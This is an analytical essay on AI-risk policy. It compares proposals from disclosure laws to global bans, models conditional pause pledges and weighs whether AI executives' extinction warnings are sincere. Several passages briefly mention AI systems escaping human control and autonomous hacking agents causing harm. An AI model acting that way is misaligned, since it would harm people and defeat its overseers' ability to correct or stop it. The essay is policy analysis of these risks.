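| Google DeepMind | Moderate; its head would support a joint pause | Weakened its pledge to pause | Added coverage of misalignment to its safety framework; overall grade C |
| Meta | Weak; Zuckerberg opposes a joint slowdown | Weakened its pledge to pause | Delayed Muse; overall grade D+ |
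| xAI | Strong from Musk, its founder | Danger thresholds with no link to decisions about release | No evidence of a meaningful safety team; overall grade F |
| Mistral | Its leaders play down the danger | No full safety framework | Weak results on safety benchmarks; overall grade F |

Without xAI, the ranking of companies by how strongly they warn would almost match their ranking by grade. But six companies is a very small sample. Even if the institute had assigned its nine overall grades at random, the company that warns most would have had a one in nine chance of coming first. The top three companies also have more money for safety staff and testing than a firm like Mistral, and they face more pressure to publish what they do. Any of these could produce the pattern even if the warnings made no company more careful.

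xAI is more informative because a single counterexample is enough to refute a general rule. Musk has warned about AI for years, and his company failed. A leader's alarm therefore doesn't guarantee a careful company.

Anthropic is more careful than its competitors on most of the available measures, so its record gives less support to critics who ask only for that. But critics who demand caution in proportion to the danger can point to its D+ for existential safety, the same grade as OpenAI's, and to its promise to pause, which it abandoned before ever having to keep it.

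## How much a risk advocate should demand of governments

A company that fears falling behind if it stops alone can still ask governments to make every company stop. Some critics therefore judge executives by whether the remedies they ask for match their warnings. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* applied this test to Amodei's January 2026 essay and called his remedies "modest". He had backed transparency laws, training models on a written set of values, research into how models work inside, coordination within the industry and progressive taxation. The article considered these measures reasonable, but "not the response of someone who genuinely believes" that AI could destabilise civilisation within a year or two.

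The New Republic conceded that any company that stopped would lose staff to competitors and be sued by its investors, while China carried on. That may excuse a company for building, but it doesn't excuse its chief executive for asking too little of governments. He could ask for a law that stopped every American developer without stopping his own company first, and under that law his staff would have no faster American competitor to join.

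In June, Amodei partly agreed with the complaint. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the measures he had supported so far, such as transparency laws and limits on chip exports, were "not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible". So his demands did fall short of the danger, and the question is whether he had good reasons for asking for less.

### From disclosure to a ban

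In January Amodei still thought transparency legislation was "the right place to start", SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the company's own proposals, says California and New York already require developers to publish a safety framework and an evaluation of each frontier model's capabilities and risks. Such laws help outsiders see a danger coming, but a developer that discloses a danger may still go ahead.

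The June essay called for a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. Outside experts would test the largest models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

The framework Anthropic (2026) proposed alongside the essay would cover developers that use more than 10^25 computing operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to report serious incidents within 15 days and publish a risk report at least every six months. An agency could fine them, forbid further releases until they corrected a violation, and in extreme cases restrict models already in use.

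Anthropic also listed ways to keep the agency from overreaching. One would require it to ask a court for each remedy. Another would bar it from acting on its own assessment of a model's risk. It could step in only if the developer's risk assessment or an independent evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, or if the required reports and evaluations were missing or inadequate. This would make the agency rely heavily on the evaluators. Anthropic admits that companies may shop around for lenient ones, and suggests assigning highly rated evaluators at random.

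In September, Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, every frontier developer would give outside evaluators the "employee-like access" that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The essay links to the website of *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from AI company employees.

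On November 30, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the most detailed account of them. Regulators could block training and internal use as well as release. After building a much more capable model, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance the next one, except for safety work, and an agency could extend the wait. The law would also block models that passed certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", as quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei proposed no values for the thresholds, leaving them to a qualified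 agency. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that OpenAI echoed his call.

David Krueger thinks none of this is enough. He called for an indefinite international moratorium, telling The Indian Express, "We need to stop building more powerful AI." Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban. In their book they suggest making it illegal to own more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 unless an international authority monitors them, and they want states to be ready to destroy a data centre that defies the ban.

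| Demand | Who would enforce it | What would end the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure laws | State or national authorities | Nothing to end, since development continues |
| Mandatory testing (Amodei, June) | A national agency, perhaps through the courts | The developer corrects the violation |
| Three steps (Amodei, September) | Companies at first, then governments | No fixed end; safety work catches up |
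| Five principles (Amodei, November) | A national agency | The waiting period runs out, or safety improves enough for the capability |
| Moratorium (Krueger) | Governments, by international agreement | No end date |
| Global ban (Yudkowsky and Soares) | States under a treaty, by force if necessary | Apparently a very long delay, until much more intelligent people can do the work |

The November plan is closer to Krueger's than it looks. If the agency set the threshold at the level of today's best models and accepted no existing safety method as adequate, the result would be a moratorium in one country. If it set the threshold high or accepted weak evidence of safety, the law would hardly affect developers. Amodei gives no thresholds, so his plan could have either result.

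### Reasons for asking for less

Advocates may ask for less because they think governments would reject a stronger demand. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described Amodei's ideas as going far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. By September, according to The Indian Express, senators were considering proposals for government-backed testing that would let courts block the most dangerous releases, and OpenAI was asking for mandatory national rules. The Hugging Face attack happened in between, so the change may have had little to do with Amodei's essay. But advocates who ask only for what seems possible now will often be slow to notice when more becomes possible.

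Moderate demands don't guarantee success either. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump refused even the September plan, which did not ask anyone to halt. An advocate who had asked him for a moratorium would also have been refused, but the public would at least have heard what the advocate thought was necessary.

Moderate demands may keep an advocate influential. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, joined Altman and Musk in supporting the September plan, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed "deliberate pacing". They are very unlikely to have endorsed Krueger's moratorium. But the plan has no numbers in it, so it commits them to little beyond the embedded evaluators that Altman promised. The argument that moderation preserves influence is also more convenient for an executive than for a professor, because a moderate law lets the executive's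 company keep building.

Badly designed rules could waste effort or do harm. Karnofsky (2024) wrote in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that premature regulation may be ill-conceived, but that waiting for mature research could take decades. He suggested starting with rough rules and revising them often, as companies do with products. Amodei wrote from experience in the June essay that when a company gives itself a fixed list of safety requirements, the ones that hardly matter can easily take up 95% of the work, while some of the biggest risks are not on the list. A company can rewrite its own list much faster than Congress can rewrite a law.

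*Policy on the AI Exponential* also names the opposite difficulty, the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. This is an annoyance with most technologies, but if a technology might kill everyone, an advocate who waits for the evidence may act too late.

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that treats AI as comparable to electricity or the internet, gives a stronger version of the worry about bad rules. If AI turns out to be normal, drastic measures against superintelligence would "make things much worse". The essay recommends reducing uncertainty and making society more resilient instead. This is a good reason for someone who doubts the danger to oppose a ban, but a much weaker one for someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, since that person has already allowed for the possibility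 that AI will be harmless.

In September Amodei also explained why he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023. He said nobody would have known what to do with the extra time, because studying the dangers of advanced AI on that year's models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are an excellent source of insight, and that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

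That answers anyone who accuses Amodei of changing his mind for no reason, but it also gives a figure for judging his proposals. Even if every wait of 60 to 90 days delayed the next model by its full length, gaining one or two years would take between four and twelve generations of models. Amodei suspects that very powerful AI is only a year or two away. The waiting period alone is therefore very unlikely to provide the time he wants, so most of that time would have to come from the thresholds or from the agency's power to extend the wait.

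Rivalry with China is the hardest of these reasons to dismiss. According to WPXI, Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If only the democracies slowed down, a delay of a year or two would erase that lead. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants to widen the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and by preventing the theft and unauthorised copying of models. The writer Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei says and the worry is manageable.

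These restrictions make his third step harder, because China is supposed to cooperate with the countries holding it back. In June, Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips among its members and deny them to outsiders. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* called this "Cold War logic in AI clothing". The Chinese newspaper Global Times responded to the September plan by accusing him of trying to exclude China from global AI governance. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that if the risks are as large as Amodei thinks, a body with wider legitimacy must be able to restrict the most dangerous systems. The institute wants the United Nations involved, but that would still require the consent of the two governments that are racing.

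### ControlAI's objection to partial measures

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, responded that the June essay did not address catastrophic risks at all. The group argued that governments must restrict the development of powerful AI, not just its deployment, and must do so worldwide. It said a coalition of democracies racing for superintelligence would still have to cut corners on safety to win, and whoever was losing would have a reason to attack before the winner's advantage became decisive. ControlAI complained that Amodei had ignored this danger of war.

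The point about deployment was a good one, because a regulator that can only block releases has no power over models that a company is still testing or keeps for its own research. The June framework required developers to report on the risks of internal use, but its proposed remedies concerned deployment. Amodei's November plan largely meets this part of the objection, since it would let regulators block training and internal use as well, but it doesn't meet the demand for a worldwide restriction.

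A partial measure can be worth having. If testing lowers the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 25%, it does a great deal of good, even though 25% is intolerable. ControlAI's objection is strongest if partial measures don't lower the risk at all, or if they persuade lawmakers that the problem is solved. Advocates can make lawmakers less likely to conclude this by saying openly that they think more is necessary. Amodei did some of this in June, when he wrote that governments might need much more aggressive rules if AI came to resemble material for nuclear weapons more than aeroplanes. But he also wrote, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves", which a legislator could easily take as permission to wait.

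Partial measures can also prepare for stronger ones. To enforce a moratorium, a government needs to know which companies are training large models, and it needs inspectors who understand the work and the legal power to stop it. A testing agency would provide some of this. But the agency could also become an obstacle to a moratorium if it got used to approving models and came to depend on the industry for its experts.

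### "We will stop if others do"

Some developers say they would support a pause if their competitors paused too. The table shows what such a pledge can achieve. Suppose A and B are two companies, or two countries, that both believe a race would probably end badly. Each cell gives the value of the outcome to A, then to B, on an invented scale from 0 to 10.

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
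| **A stops** | 8, 8 | 1, 6 |
| **A continues** | 6, 1 | 4, 4 |

If B stops, A should stop too, because a joint pause is worth 8 to A and winning is worth only 6, since the winner's own system may kill everyone. If B continues, A should continue, because stopping alone is worth 1 and racing is worth 4. When A has to guess, it should stop only if it thinks B is more than 60% likely to stop. A conditional pledge removes this gamble, because A never has to stop while B continues.

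Two conditional pledges don't by themselves produce a pause, because if each side waits for the other, both can keep racing forever without breaking their word. They need a date or an event that stops everyone at once. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed using a failed safety test as the trigger. If a model turned out to have sufficiently dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause and notify the others, who would pause related work too. They would resume only after meeting agreed safety conditions.

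The pledge also becomes less reliable if A is less frightened. Suppose A values winning at 9, more than the 8 it gets from a joint pause. A now has a reason to promise to stop and then cheat. If B catches A and starts racing again, A ends up with 4, so cheating is worth

9 × (1 − d) + 4 × d = 9 − 5d

where d is the chance that B finds out in time. Cheating doesn't pay if d is above 20%. A developer that truly fears superintelligence thus needs less policing than one that only says it does, but B can't tell which kind it is dealing with and has to insist on inspections either way.

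Inspectors could fairly easily detect the training of a frontier model, because it takes a large data centre full of specialised chips, which is hard to hide and uses a lot of power. A training method that gets more out of the same chips is much harder to detect. Exceptions for safety work, like the one in Amodei's waiting period, also make checking harder because much safety research makes models more useful too. Amodei calls evaluators embedded in the companies the key to verifying any promise to slow down, but Zvi notes that companies have not so far given them as much access as employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. An American company would presumably show a Chinese inspector even less. The Toda Peace Institute suggests drawing on decades of experience with arms control, where rivals who distrusted each other still had to agree on what to inspect.

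Amodei has not clearly made a conditional pledge. In November he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not get there first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. Zvi asks him whether he would want an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Such a pause would remove the first reason but not the other two. If those two are enough to make him reject it, then his disagreement with the people who demand a universal pause isn't about rivalry, and critics should argue with him about whether AI can be made safe.

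Amodei promises that if Anthropic ever stopped believing that AI can be built safely, "we would stop". Unlike a pledge to stop if others do, this doesn't depend on anyone else, so it is stronger in one respect. But no outsider can tell when Anthropic has stopped believing it, and Zvi sees no explanation of how Amodei would discover that he was wrong.

### A climb to Armageddon

ControlAI complains that partial measures do too little. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* that safety measures could do harm. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet above the ground when she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will not prevent the fall, but it will help her climb to a height from which the fall may kill her, so it would be wrong to give it to her.

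Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will occur. (They count an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

The argument's conclusion is that we should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues admit that this is highly implausible and present the argument as a puzzle about which premise to reject.

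To illustrate the argument, suppose AI has a 50% chance of failing in any year, and a failure does one unit of damage in year one, two units in year two, and so on. On average, the first failure comes in year two and does two units of damage. If a safety measure cuts the yearly chance to 25%, the average first failure comes in year four and does four units, so halving the yearly risk doubles the expected damage.

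Optimists reject the first premise because they think safety can improve faster than the danger grows. In the example, suppose that each year without a failure also brings some chance that researchers make AI permanently safe. The safety measure then lowers the expected damage if that chance is above about 26% a year. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can keep up, because it depends on fallible people and devices. Near-perfect safety also requires very precise control, while almost any careless use of great power does damage. Even if AI improved safety as much as it increased the danger, the balance would fluctuate, and one bad period could be enough to cause a failure. These are reasons to expect difficulty, but they are far from showing that failure is certain.

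Others try to limit the damage, as one might put a net under the climber. This challenges the second premise, since a high fall into a net may be better than a low fall onto rock. Cappelen and colleagues answer that undoing damage is usually harder than causing it, and that nobody can bring back the dead. They concede that some measures make a fall both less likely and less harmful, like handles the climber can use on the way up and grab if she falls. A reliable way to shut down an AI system might be one such measure.

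One can also reject the focus on the first failure. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack much larger, yet we obviously should save it. Cappelen and colleagues accept this but point out that AI may be different, because a small disaster might lead people to prevent a large one. AI that seems safe may also attract more money and become dangerous sooner, which is close to what Michael Nielsen fears.

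However, if early failures are useful because people learn from them, they don't have to kill 10,000 people. The Hugging Face attack killed nobody, and Amodei gave it as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. A developer that reports its near misses may let people learn the same lessons without an actual failure, so even disclosure, the weakest demand on the list, could be useful.

The argument also assumes that the climber keeps climbing. Giving her chalk is different from persuading her to stop, and Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible responses. Their reasoning is therefore strongest against rules that let developers build a more powerful model once the current one is certified as safe. It is weaker against thresholds that cap capability, and hardly counts against a moratorium while it lasts. But if failure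 is certain once the climb resumes, a temporary halt only postpones it. Only a permanent ban would prevent it, and even Yudkowsky and Soares don't appear to demand one.

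## The charge that the warnings are insincere

Critics who find the executives' demands too modest often conclude that the executives don't believe their own warnings. Some argue that nobody who feared extinction would build the technology that might cause it. Others say that companies warn of danger because it helps sell their products or because frightened lawmakers will pass rules that hurt smaller rivals. Alexander replied to the second group in October 2026 and called their stories "clearly false". His evidence is good, but it doesn't rule out every version of the charge.

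### Whether people who fear AI would build it

The economist Dean Baker writes in *The Big Whine* (2026) that if Musk, Altman and Amodei really think their AI could do something catastrophic, they should "shut the company down". He compares them to a fertiliser company that announces its product is a horrible carcinogen but keeps turning it out by the truckload, and concludes that "something here doesn't add up".

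Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a way to measure how much their conduct proves. Call someone who issues the warning without believing it a pretender. Then

odds of belief after seeing the conduct = odds before × (chance that a believer would act this way ÷ chance that a pretender would)

Suppose a critic starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that an executive believes the warning. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that 80% of believers in that position would build AI, and 95% of pretenders would. Learning that the executive is building AI should then lower the critic's estimate only slightly, to about 46% (odds of 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84).

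Only the ratio between the two chances matters, so if 8% of believers and 9.5% of pretenders would build, the answer is still 46%. To bring even odds down to 10%, pretenders would have to be nine times as likely to build as believers, for example 95% against about 11%.

Baker evidently thinks that few people who believe the warnings would build superintelligence. But believers have several reasons to build it, besides the claim that others will do it anyway. The software engineer Sean Goedecke lists some in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*. Many AI researchers think humanity needs superintelligence to survive in the long run. Many also expect the first superintelligence to stop all other AI research, so they think it matters enormously who builds it first. These may be bad reasons, but someone who finds them convincing can build superintelligence and still sincerely believe the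 warnings. People also act against their beliefs without any reason. Most smokers know that smoking may kill them, so the fact that they smoke doesn't show that they doubt it.

Giving something up is better evidence of sincerity, because a pretender has little to gain by it. Suppose, for illustration, that a believer is ten times as likely as a pretender to resign and forfeit shares. Even odds that the person is sincere then rise to ten to one, a probability of about 91%.

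Some people who warn about AI have made or risked real sacrifices. Daniel Kokotajlo, who according to Alexander puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%, risked his shares when he refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement clause. OpenAI dropped its threat to take back shares once the threat became public, but he couldn't have counted on that. Alexander thinks Jacob Coxon also gave up shares likely worth millions. Bode (2026) stresses in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for "all of four months". Technology companies usually hand over an employee's first shares after a year, so he probably gave up shares he expected to earn, not shares he already owned. That is a smaller sacrifice, though few people would make it for a belief they didn't hold. Zvi reports in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that Robert O'Callahan, whose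 team at Google DeepMind was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, also resigned because he thinks AI is already progressing too fast.

These resignations are strong evidence about the people who resigned and much weaker evidence about the executives, who kept their jobs. Coxon, however, wrote that the executives choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", but that he hears "the same people express fear privately", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). If so, the public warnings are milder than what the executives believe. But this is one former employee's account of private conversations, and outsiders can't check it.

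Some of those who stay have explained why. The nonprofit Palisade Research filmed current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and has published twelve of the interviews, which SMARTmania summarises in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high, and says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly lowers the risk. On the subject of marketing, his colleague Mary Phuong invites viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, puts the chance at about 50% and told Reuters that the companies could simply stop on their own. Palisade found its subjects through its own contacts and admits they are not representative.

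Zvi sees evidence of sincerity in the shortage of current employees in such interviews. The companies, Anthropic especially, discourage their staff from discussing extinction, so former employees talk more than current ones. The only person from Anthropic among the twelve, Jeffrey Ladish, had already left. Zvi argues that a company that wanted to spread the story would not silence the employees most eager to tell it. This is a reasonable point, though a company may want to control how its staff describe the danger, as companies do with most subjects.

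Even if a critic proves that an executive is a hypocrite, the warning may still be true. If a fertiliser company announced that its product caused cancer but kept selling it, people would have the fertiliser tested rather than conclude that it was safe. Baker himself doesn't doubt that there is "some possibility" of AI leading to extinction, although he thinks Donald Trump is far more likely to cause it by starting a nuclear war.

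In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport separates the question of whether the warnings are sincere from whether they are true and whether the people giving them are behaving well. He believes Hubinger and Marks when they say they fear extinction, but he thinks they are mistaken, because he doesn't believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. He also condemns their conduct, because agents with hacking tools and no supervision can do great harm without being superintelligent. He guesses that the companies could stop work on such agents with "essentially zero impact" on projected revenue, so he blames a quasi-religious faith in technological salvation more than greed.

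### Whether danger sells

In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. Suppose a company boasts that its software can make people buy anything. A critic repeats the boast as a warning, and readers become more convinced that the software works, though nobody has checked.

Vinsel was writing about academics and journalists, but AI executives are accused of producing both the hype and the alarm themselves. Zeteo reports a widespread suspicion that their forecasts are "backdoor assurances of AI potency" meant to inflate share prices. Michael Burry, the investor who foresaw the 2008 housing crash, dismissed the warnings as "hype and puffery" (quoted in Goble, 2026, *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide*). The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had made a similar accusation in 2023.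 He recalled the mathematician John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, that some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin.

The New Republic makes the most detailed case. It argues that Amodei's January 2026 essay is "a pitch deck too", because investors who read that AI is the most consequential technology in history will want to own some of it. Anthropic's claim to be the responsible company also sets it apart from its competitors. Seventeen days after the essay came out, Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion.

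The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because investors take weeks or months to negotiate a deal of that size, and press reports had put Anthropic's value at about $350 billion before the essay appeared.

The content of the warnings is a better test of sincerity. A typical warning claims that AI will be extremely powerful, which may attract investors, and that its makers may be unable to control it, which ought to worry them. A company that only wanted to advertise would claim that its AI will be both powerful and controllable. Amodei's essays come fairly close to this, because he thinks people can build AI safely and that his company is trying to. Hubinger's post does not, because no marketing department would choose to announce that the company has no plan for controlling its future product and is "not clearly on track to" have one.

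Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, assumes that the warnings should put investors off. On October 5, 2026, with Anthropic's listing approaching, he wrote to Amodei that he did not understand how the company could ask Americans for their savings while warning that its product "could ultimately lead to their extinction". Stan (2026), in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*, reports that the letter quotes Hubinger's estimate and Amodei's own 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Moreno accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" and of not telling Americans how the technology can defend against the threats he describes.

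This is a charge of inconsistency and scaremongering, not of a scheme to sell shares. A fairly simple answer is that American law requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose important risks. If Amodei believes there is a 25% chance of disaster, investors would have much more reason to complain if he didn't tell them.

Vinsel's idea is useful mainly as advice to check what AI can do before admiring or fearing it. Critics of the industry can forget to do this too. The New Republic, in the same article that accuses Anthropic of selling through fear, writes that the technology "has assumed a life of its own" and that "we are sprinting toward a cliff". These claims are at least as dramatic as Amodei's and make his product sound just as impressive. Independent investigations such as METR's study of the Hugging Face attack are better evidence than the word of Amodei or the magazine.

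### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle explained in 1983 how people with very different motives can end up supporting the same law. Many places in the American South banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong, and they gave politicians a respectable reason to pass it. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited from the ban because their legal competitors had to close for the day.

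Andreessen applied this to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). His Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity. His bootleggers are executives who would earn more if new rules protected a few approved companies from start-ups and open-source software. He warned that the bootleggers usually win, as he thought the big American banks had after the financial reforms of 2010. He also suspected academics and campaigners who are paid to criticise AI of being bootleggers. By this standard he has an interest too, because his own firm invests in technology start-ups and could lose money under strict AI rules.

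In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, described his fear of the technology. Sacks blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. He repeated the charge after Amodei's essay of November 30, 2026. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), he said the essay's plan would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses use.

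Fixed costs weigh more heavily on smaller developers. If audits and paperwork cost every developer $20 million a year (an invented figure), that is 4% of revenue for a company with sales of $500 million and 0.04% for one with sales of $50 billion. Eric Miller, a regulatory adviser, argues in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) that Anthropic can pay people to understand and follow complicated rules, while a ten-person start-up can't. He compares the company to a drug maker that designs the approval process for cheap generic copies of its own medicines. Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, also thinks the companies are using unproven warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals.

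Large American developers do have a commercial reason to want such restrictions. A September report by Mozilla estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were just over four months behind the best closed American ones. Open-weight models are often cheaper, and many come from China. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, says in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that OpenAI and Anthropic "don't have huge moats", meaning that little protects them from competitors. He also thinks the companies' views on safety are often "very genuinely held".

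One can judge whether a company wants to use a law against its competitors by looking at whom the law would cover. The 2025 California law that Anthropic supported puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The framework Anthropic proposed in June 2026 would also apply only to very large developers. Miller's ten-person start-up would be exempt, as would most businesses that adapt a small model for their own use. A law based on Amodei's November plan would need a similar exemption to avoid Sacks' objection.

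The framework would still be harder on large developers that release open-weight models. A regulator can order a company to withdraw a model that runs on the company's own servers, but nobody can recall or fix a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so its developer would have to satisfy the regulator before release. This would help Anthropic. Someone who feared open-weight models would also want this rule, because people who download a model can remove its safeguards. Ya Libnan notes that safety advocates have long worried about this. The provision is therefore about equally consistent with a sincere motive and a selfish one.

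Miller also counts Amodei's support for limits on chip exports as part of the scheme. But he argues that the limits have backfired because China has responded by building its own chip industry. If he is right, the policy is a poor way to protect Anthropic from competition, and greed is a weaker explanation for Amodei's support.

Some critics suspect a different commercial motive. Developers are spending enormous sums on a race that perhaps nobody can win, and an agreement to slow down would let them all spend less. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* mentions this theory without endorsing it. The theory fits calls for pacing better than the usual story about start-ups, because it explains why leading developers would accept limits on themselves. It would also make a slowdown look more like a cartel. But executives who feared extinction would welcome the saving just as much.

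Yandle's theory doesn't require the Baptists to be lying, and the same person can be both a Baptist and a bootlegger. Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It*, which is hostile to risk advocates, accuses them of wanting permanent control over who may build AI, but still describes most of them as "genuinely sincere". Goble similarly writes that "a real danger and a commercial advantage can coexist". The charge of regulatory capture is therefore a good reason to read a proposed law closely, but weak evidence that no law is needed.

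### Whether outsiders are as worried

Alexander's reply to these theories has three parts. He first claims that experts who don't work for big AI companies are "just as concerned as the ones who are". If so, company profits can't be what makes people warn.

His main evidence is the survey by Grace and colleagues, the latest in a series that the research group AI Impacts has run since 2016. They ran it in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published in six leading journals and conferences in 2023. It received 2,052 answers, a response rate of 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

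The general question asked how likely AI was to wipe out humanity or leave it powerless in a similarly lasting and serious way. The average answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%. A year earlier, the same question had produced an average of 16.2% and a median of 5%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). AI Impacts also asked two variants of the question in 2024. Of the 1,489 people who answered across all three versions, 51% put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

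With a response rate of 10%, the result depends heavily on who chose to answer. *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) presented the previous round, in which about 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe on this scale. In the online discussion of the paper, Paul Christiano wrote, as an example, that if worried researchers were three times as likely to answer as the others, the true share would be only about 20%. The same correction lowers the newer figure of 51% to about 26%, so about one researcher in four would still see at least a 10% chance of such a catastrophe.

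In a more extreme example, the organisers of an event on AI risk at Harvard University asked the audience a similar question beforehand, and the average answer was 50.5%. People who attend such an event are not typical, and the result shows how much a survey can depend on who takes part.

The survey also can't support Alexander's claim that outsiders are *just as* concerned as insiders. AI Impacts thinks the survey probably includes too few researchers from frontier developers, because those companies now publish less, so there is no good figure for insiders. Marks thinks concern rises with seniority inside the companies, which would make insiders more worried than outsiders. But Alexander's argument doesn't require the two groups to be equally concerned, only that many researchers without a share in an AI company fear disaster.

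The outsiders probably did not learn their fear only from the companies. In the survey's first round, in 2016, the median researcher already put a 5% chance on the long-run effect of human-level AI being "extremely bad", with extinction as the example. OpenAI was less than a year old at the time, and Anthropic did not exist.

Between October 1 and 9, 2026, the news site Cybernews ran a smaller, more recent poll of 103 researchers who had published on AI. It found that 30.4% thought it very plausible that an AI system able to improve itself could pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% thought it somewhat plausible, and 7.8% thought it not plausible at all. Almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, yet 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026).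 The poll adds only a little to the larger survey, because a "major risk" need not mean extinction and the poll came soon after Coxon's posts had put the subject in the news.

Alexander also cites Hinton, who said after leaving Google that there was a 10% to 50% chance that his invention would destroy humanity. This September Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times. That is close to Hubinger's figure, and Hinton has no AI company to promote. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, isn't worried, and Alexander points out that LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Of these three, the one offering reassurance has the clearest commercial interest. But three people are far too few to establish a pattern, and LeCun may be right.

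### What the executives said before they had companies

Alexander also argues that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. On October 27, 2013, Amodei took part in a discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about how to keep superintelligence from destroying humanity. The record runs to 62 pages. At the time, Amodei didn't work in the technology industry, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed.

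In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei said on the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and that he hoped to make them cooperate. That year he hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, to advise the company on policy and ethics. Hedley proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley later told the New Yorker that Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. Hedley's proposal closely resembles the plan Amodei published in September 2026.

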